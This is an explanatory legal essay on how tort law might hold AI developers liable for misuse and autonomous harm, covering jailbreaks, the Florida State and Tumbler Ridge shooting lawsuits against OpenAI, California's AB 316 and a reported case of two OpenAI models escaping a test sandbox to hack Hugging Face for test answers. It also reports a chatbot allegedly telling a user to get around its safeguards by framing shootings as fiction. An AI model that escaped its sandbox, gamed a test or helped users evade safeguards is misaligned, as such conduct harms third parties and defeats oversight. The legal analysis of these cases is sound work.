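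Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much negligence liability can accomplish. In a 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil repeats his objection that there may be no reasonable precaution for a court to demand. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks an AI company would invite punitive damages if it defended a dangerous release by saying it couldn't make the model any safer. He found no case in which a developer had tried this defense.

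Weil's worry about negligence still has some force, however, because few AI models will be too harmful to release to anyone. A plaintiff would usually have to persuade a jury that the developer should have withheld a widely useful product, and the Third Restatement's drafters accept that judges may rule out claims that making a product was itself negligent.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine to help plaintiffs. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a human, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. The victims of Weil's phishing agent could then reach a jury without identifying a missing safeguard, but the developer could still win by showing that it had been careful.

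### Dismissal for want of duty

Even if a court adopts Weil's view of proximate cause and does not treat the crime in the arson case as a superseding cause, the developer can still argue that it owed the tenant no duty of care and ask the judge to dismiss the claim. OpenAI has already used a no-duty defense in court.

In comment h to section 19 of the Third Restatement, the drafters explain when a judge might agree. Shops routinely sell cars and guns, and it is somewhat foreseeable that some buyers will misuse them. The drafters thought it would be "troublesome" to send claims that a shop had failed to screen its customers straight to juries, so they wanted judges to review such claims first on public policy grounds. They mention rulings that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licenses. A judge can accept that the harm was foreseeable and still dismiss the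 claim, even if foreseeability is defined broadly at the proximate cause stage.

Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many AI misuse claims early, because the cost of lawsuits and the risk of mistaken verdicts could lead even careful companies to withhold useful capabilities. But he thinks a user's family should have a real chance of success if a model gave suicide information to the user despite strong signs of distress, and the developer hadn't installed readily available monitoring.

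Victims who lose only money have another problem, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, Ramakrishnan says, nobody is liable in negligence under existing doctrine. The phishing victims would have the same problem. He proposes that courts recognize a new duty to take care not to release AI agents whose conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if the agents were legal persons.

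### "Nobody could have predicted that"

When an AI agent causes harm on its own, the developer is likely to say nobody could have foreseen how it happened. Cecil Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* gives the example of a home agent that turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and sets fire to something nearby. The plaintiff will say the developer should have expected agents to injure people, while the developer will point to the exact chain of events, which probably nobody had imagined.

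Lior thinks the choice between these descriptions will decide the proximate cause question. She favors the general one because AI companies sell systems they know can pursue the wrong goals, and she thinks existing doctrine already allows that description. According to Abungu, Weil takes the same view.

Abungu would make the main change at the duty stage, in states such as Connecticut where judges still rely heavily on foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists. Courts there would treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may physically injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Abungu argues that developers choose to make their systems opaque by putting accuracy and efficiency ahead of designs that people can interpret and predict, so they shouldn't benefit when the result surprises them.

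Developers probably don't have much choice about how predictable their models are. Weil says nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. If nobody can build an equally capable model that is also predictable, the developer's only choice was whether to release the model. Abungu's conclusion can rest on that choice too, but the argument is then much like Ramakrishnan's point about dangerous drugs.

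In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Sunayana Rane argues that ordinary people can't predict what an AI system will do. They read each other's intentions through shared biology, experience and culture, and this fails with a system that only sounds human. Developers could learn much more if they spent the time and money, but they have the least incentive to do so. Rane would make responsibility depend on what each party knew, or should have known, about the system's tendencies, and on whether that party acted responsibly with that knowledge.

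On this approach, a developer doesn't have to predict the stove fire to be liable for it. It may be enough that ordinary testing would have shown the agent switching on appliances without checking for hazards. But a tendency that no reasonable test would have revealed would still be unforeseeable. Rane's view of users also matters for the 2025 bills, which exempt a developer from strict liability if the user could reasonably have anticipated the conduct. Her view suggests that users usually couldn't.

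### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, such as a request to play a robber in a story. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, imagine someone who finds an elaborate jailbreak, gives the model a script of abuse to improvise from, and connects it to social media to bully vulnerable people. They think this person might be a superseding cause, and that holding users liable makes more sense the more they modify the system. But they add that a plaintiff could still argue that the developer should have taken better precautions.

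One could turn this sliding scale into a rule that only sophisticated jailbreaks are superseding causes. A developer would remain liable if a teenager got past its safeguards by framing a request as a bedtime story, but not if doing so took weeks of expert work. The problem with this rule is that an expert may spend weeks finding a jailbreak that anyone can then copy in a minute.

The rule also fits badly with section 449, under which a watchman who falls asleep on the job can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Developers install safeguards to stop people who want harmful help, and some of those people will try hard to get around them. The difficulty of the jailbreak matters more to breach than to superseding cause. If no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the user, the developer isn't liable for having weak ones, and the court may never reach the question of superseding cause.

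Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) is mainly about criminal law, but it describes how this argument might go. The developer says that the user bypassed its safeguards, much as a manufacturer says that someone altered its product after the sale. The other side then turns to the developer's own audits and red-teaming (testers attacking a model to find its weaknesses), which may show that the company knew its model could help with the crime. Krook also cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese hackers had jailbroken Claude and used it against thirty targets. After that report, a major developer would find it hard to call a cyberattack using a jailbroken model unforeseeable.

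### Evidence that developers would rather not have

A company has a reason not to run tests that can prove it foresaw the harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer can cite its testing as proof of care. But the same records may help a plaintiff prove causation, and may show that the company knew about the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often push them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds the incentive especially disturbing for AI because the public relies so heavily on developers to find out how dangerous their models are.

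Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove what the company knew, but evidence of bad behavior would still increase damages. Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability could make matters worse. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy, the victims may be unable to prove which model was involved, whereas logs could have shown this if the model had run on the company's own servers. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the company's liability even though it is riskier. Strict liability would remove a deterrent that negligence provides, which is the risk that a jury will find that choice careless.

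The way courts judge foreseeability could strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to avoid testing its models. If courts look at what a particular developer found, a company that never tested its model has a better defense. Rane's approach could have this effect if courts considered only what the company actually knew and ignored what it should have known. The general approach that Weil and Lior favor carries less of this risk. If a court assumes that every developer can foresee that agents will injure people and that criminals will use models, a company gains nothing on foreseeability by staying ignorant. However, a company that does test could still have its findings used against it on breach and punitive damages.

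Rane wants regulators to require developers to test their systems and publish the results. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they injure someone after failing to investigate or disclose harms, or failing to hire independent evaluators, but he doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he published a Wall Street Journal article titled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", but he now thinks that officials or independent experts must have the legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt.

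## How courts and legislatures treat misuse and autonomous action

No US court appears to have decided whether a user's violent crime is a superseding cause in a suit against an AI developer. The closest cases are lawsuits over two mass shootings, one at Florida State University in April 2025 and one in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In both, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped the attacker, and its developer, OpenAI, has asked a federal judge to dismiss the claims. Neither judge seems to have ruled by early December 2026. A judge deciding such a motion generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and considers whether they would support a legal claim, so a ruling against OpenAI would not establish what ChatGPT did.

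### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University's student union in Tallahassee, including Tiru Chabba, who worked for a food service company. In May 2026, Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

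In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT, in which he discussed his loneliness, suicide and earlier school shootings. He allegedly uploaded photos of guns, and ChatGPT identified the guns and explained how to use them. He also allegedly asked how many victims it would take to make the national news, and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered both questions, giving weekday lunchtimes as the busy period, and the shooting began just before noon. Joshi says that ChatGPT never flagged the conversations for human review.

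Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors have made similar claims about ChatGPT's advice on the time, place and weapons. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation and said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." The Rhode Island and New York bills make a similar comparison with a human, but they don't cover misuse.

Joshi is suing for negligence, product defects, and negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously. She argues that the shooting was foreseeable, both because OpenAI knew in general that ChatGPT could help people commit crimes and because Ikner's own chats would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack. But she also says that no human reviewed the chats. To win on the second argument, she would probably have to show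 that a careful company would have had a person or a program looking for signs of a planned attack.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), which suggests that the company is also relying on free speech. A survivor of the shooting filed another federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

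Joshi may have more trouble with factual cause than with superseding cause. Anyone at the university could have worked out without ChatGPT that the student union is busy at lunchtime. By her own account, the shotgun that ChatGPT had explained failed to fire, so the gunman used a handgun. Her allegation that months of flattering conversation emboldened him doesn't have this weakness, since it doesn't depend on information he could have found elsewhere, but it will be much harder to prove.

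### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI acknowledges that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another one.

The plaintiffs say OpenAI knew much more than that. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), they allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" and that a safety team recommended sending the chats to the police, but that the company's leaders vetoed this and only closed the account. The plaintiffs say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. OpenAI calls that "absolutely false", but it doesn't dispute that it never told the police, and its chief executive,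 Sam Altman, has apologized for not telling them. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated whether to call the police.

Families and victims filed seven cases in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs joined them in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's government has also sued in federal court in California, and it too alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected the staff's recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

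OpenAI first argued, in dozens of motions filed in September, that the cases should be heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A later motion, which the court released in less redacted form on December 7, addresses liability itself. OpenAI says the law did not require it to report Van Rootselaar to the police, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026). Psychotherapists have a special duty to warn when a patient clearly threatens a particular person, but OpenAI denies that chatbot developers have the same duty.

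The company also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. After she complained about a newer version, her use of ChatGPT allegedly fell by over 90 percent. These points bear on breach and factual cause, because they suggest that the safeguards were reasonable and that she may have got what she wanted elsewhere. But the refusals were also repeated signs that something was wrong with this user.

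On December 3, in the only notable ruling so far, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs but withheld advice about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She described ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue in these cases". Her description doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable, but it means the cases are about more than whether the company should have called the police.

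Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that her workaround was an independent act that ended its liability.

### What a ruling would show

OpenAI's defense in the Tumbler Ridge cases rests mainly on duty. In the Florida case, it rests on duty, foreseeability and, apparently, free speech. A win for OpenAI could therefore leave the law of superseding cause unchanged.

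| OpenAI's argument | Where it made it | What a win on this ground would show about superseding cause |
|---|---|---|
| The cases belong in British Columbia | Tumbler Ridge | Nothing, because a Canadian court would then decide them |
| It had no duty to warn | Both | Little, unless the judge found no duty because the shooting was unforeseeable |
| It could not have known the plan | Florida State | Possibly a lot, because the judge might say whether a developer must foresee the plan or only the kind of crime |
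| Free speech | Florida State, apparently | Nothing, because this defense could succeed even if the crime was foreseeable |

A judge could also accept part of the duty argument, dismissing the claim that OpenAI should have called the police but letting the claim about ChatGPT's responses continue. The law imposes a duty to protect people from someone else only in special situations, such as the therapist's, while the Third Restatement's default duty would probably cover what ChatGPT wrote. After such a ruling, OpenAI would have more reason to argue that the shooter's crime was a superseding cause.

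A superseding cause argument would not be easy to win under section 449, because the carelessness the plaintiffs allege is OpenAI's failure to guard against users planning violence. This may be why OpenAI has emphasized duty so heavily.

The Florida case is a better test of Weil's broad concept of foreseeability than Tumbler Ridge. If the allegations in Tumbler Ridge are true, OpenAI's staff had identified the future attacker, or at least the attacker's account, and a court would hardly need Weil's concept to hold that violence was foreseeable. In Florida, nobody at OpenAI is alleged to have noticed Ikner. If the court accepts "could not have known what he planned" as a defense, it is asking whether his particular plan was foreseeable. If it rejects that defense, it may be asking whether that kind of crime was foreseeable, as Weil wants.

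Judges have allowed similar claims to go forward. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida partly denied a motion to dismiss claims including negligence and strict liability, the National Law Review notes. But that case arose from a teenage user's suicide, so the judge didn't have to decide whether a developer is liable when a user attacks someone else.

### California's AB 316

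California has enacted a narrower rule than the Rhode Island and New York bills propose. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (statute quoted in Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025).

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the analysis for the final Assembly vote, connects this argument to superseding cause. Defendants can escape liability when an independent force breaks the causal chain, and the bill's supporters worried that developers would describe their own models as such a force. According to the analysis, nobody had tested the argument in court. AI companies had relied on other defenses, such as free speech and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what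 other people post. Air Canada made a similar argument in a dispute over bad fare advice, calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity", and lost, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

AB 316 leaves most other arguments alone. The text that CalMatters publishes expressly allows "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". It also allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". A developer can still argue that:

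- its model made no difference to what happened
- no reasonable developer would have expected harm of this kind
- a user, or a company that modified the model, should bear some or all of the blame

The developer presumably can't ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the model, though, because the statute defines AI as a "system", not a person or entity.

The legislative analysis gives the example of a company that skips some recommended tests of its navigation software. A car using the software speeds up at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company can't argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause. The pedestrian still has to prove that skipping the tests was careless and that it led to the injury.

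TechNet, the industry group that opposes Rhode Island's bill, told California legislators that AB 316 would eliminate "key arguments regarding foreseeability" and risk creating strict liability. Baker Botts disagrees, and the statute's text supports its view. The legislative analysis is less clear. It describes the bill as intended to foreclose the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but also explains that defendants may still present evidence about foreseeability, so both plaintiffs and developers could cite it.

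AB 316 changes almost nothing in cases of misuse. The arsonist is another person, so the developer can still argue in a California court that his crime was a superseding cause. OpenAI could make the same argument about Van Rootselaar.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would go much further. The bill's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful models when those models cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

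The institute's bill rules out more defenses than AB 316 does. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted on its own or "acted unexpectedly". California still allows a version of the second argument as evidence about foreseeability.

The summary doesn't expressly address whether a user's crime relieves the developer of liability. The bill seems designed for such cases, since the institute's leading example of a catastrophe is a model that helps to develop a bioweapon, usually at someone's request. It makes developers strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" that their models cause and exempts end users from the new liability. But a developer could still argue that a terrorist, rather than the model, caused the deaths. Strict liability alone doesn't defeat that argument, as the Anchorage explosives case showed, so a legislature that wanted to rule it out would do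 better to say so in the statute.

For open-weight models, the bill limits liability to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. This would give a developer that released its model's weights more room to call a crime unforeseeable than one that kept its model on its own servers. That is a little strange, because open weights are harder to protect against misuse. But some limit is probably necessary, since a developer can't track every modified copy of its model forever. Weil's view that Meta shouldn't pay for everything that follows from releasing Llama 4 reflects the same concern.

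The bill also leaves out Weil's condition about externalized benefits, and would impose strict liability whenever the damage is large enough. Neither shooting comes close to the threshold of 100 deaths, but the bill also counts harm over any 12-month period, so a series of smaller crimes might together reach it. Existing law would continue to apply to harm below the threshold.

### When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face

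The best test of autonomous action so far happened in July 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped the closed computer environment where OpenAI was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to problems they had been set. No human directed the attack, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026).

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California. OpenAI couldn't blame a criminal user, because there wasn't one, and AB 316 would stop it from blaming the models. There would also be no penniless attacker to whom a jury could assign most of the fault. On these points, Hugging Face would be in a much stronger position than the families in the shooting cases.

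OpenAI could still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable. According to the blog, the company's position is that it underestimated how good its models were at hacking. The answer depends on how specifically the court describes the harm. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted that these models would escape and attack this company to cheat on a test, but it almost certainly could have predicted that a model under test might get out and damage someone else's computers, because that risk is one of the main reasons for testing it in a closed environment. The broader description fits section 449 better.

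AB 316 is awkward to apply here. It bars OpenAI from arguing that the models did this by themselves but lets it argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to do it, and the same evidence could support both arguments. A judge could exclude the barred defense without changing the outcome of the trial. So even in California, much depends on how broadly the court describes the harm that the developer had to foresee, which is the part of the law Weil wants to change. The institute's bill would remove the argument that the behavior was unexpected, but only if the hack had been bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

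Even if Hugging Face won on foreseeability, it would still have to show that OpenAI was careless. If a careful company could have missed the weakness that let the models out, OpenAI might win without raising superseding cause. If Hugging Face lost only money, the limits on negligence claims for purely financial harm might also apply.

Strict liability would avoid the dispute about carelessness. The blog, which discusses English law, draws a comparison with *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a famous strict liability case from the 1860s. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbor's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he didn't know how the shafts connected to the mine. Later English cases require that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not how it happened, which is close to what Weil wants from American courts.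 OpenAI was still holding its models when they escaped, just as the mill owner was storing the water.

The blog nevertheless says English courts are unlikely to create a new form of strict liability for AI, because negligence law can deal with most of these incidents. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic now know much more about what their agents can do. OpenAI may have a decent argument that it couldn't have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, but that argument would be much weaker if its models did the same thing again.
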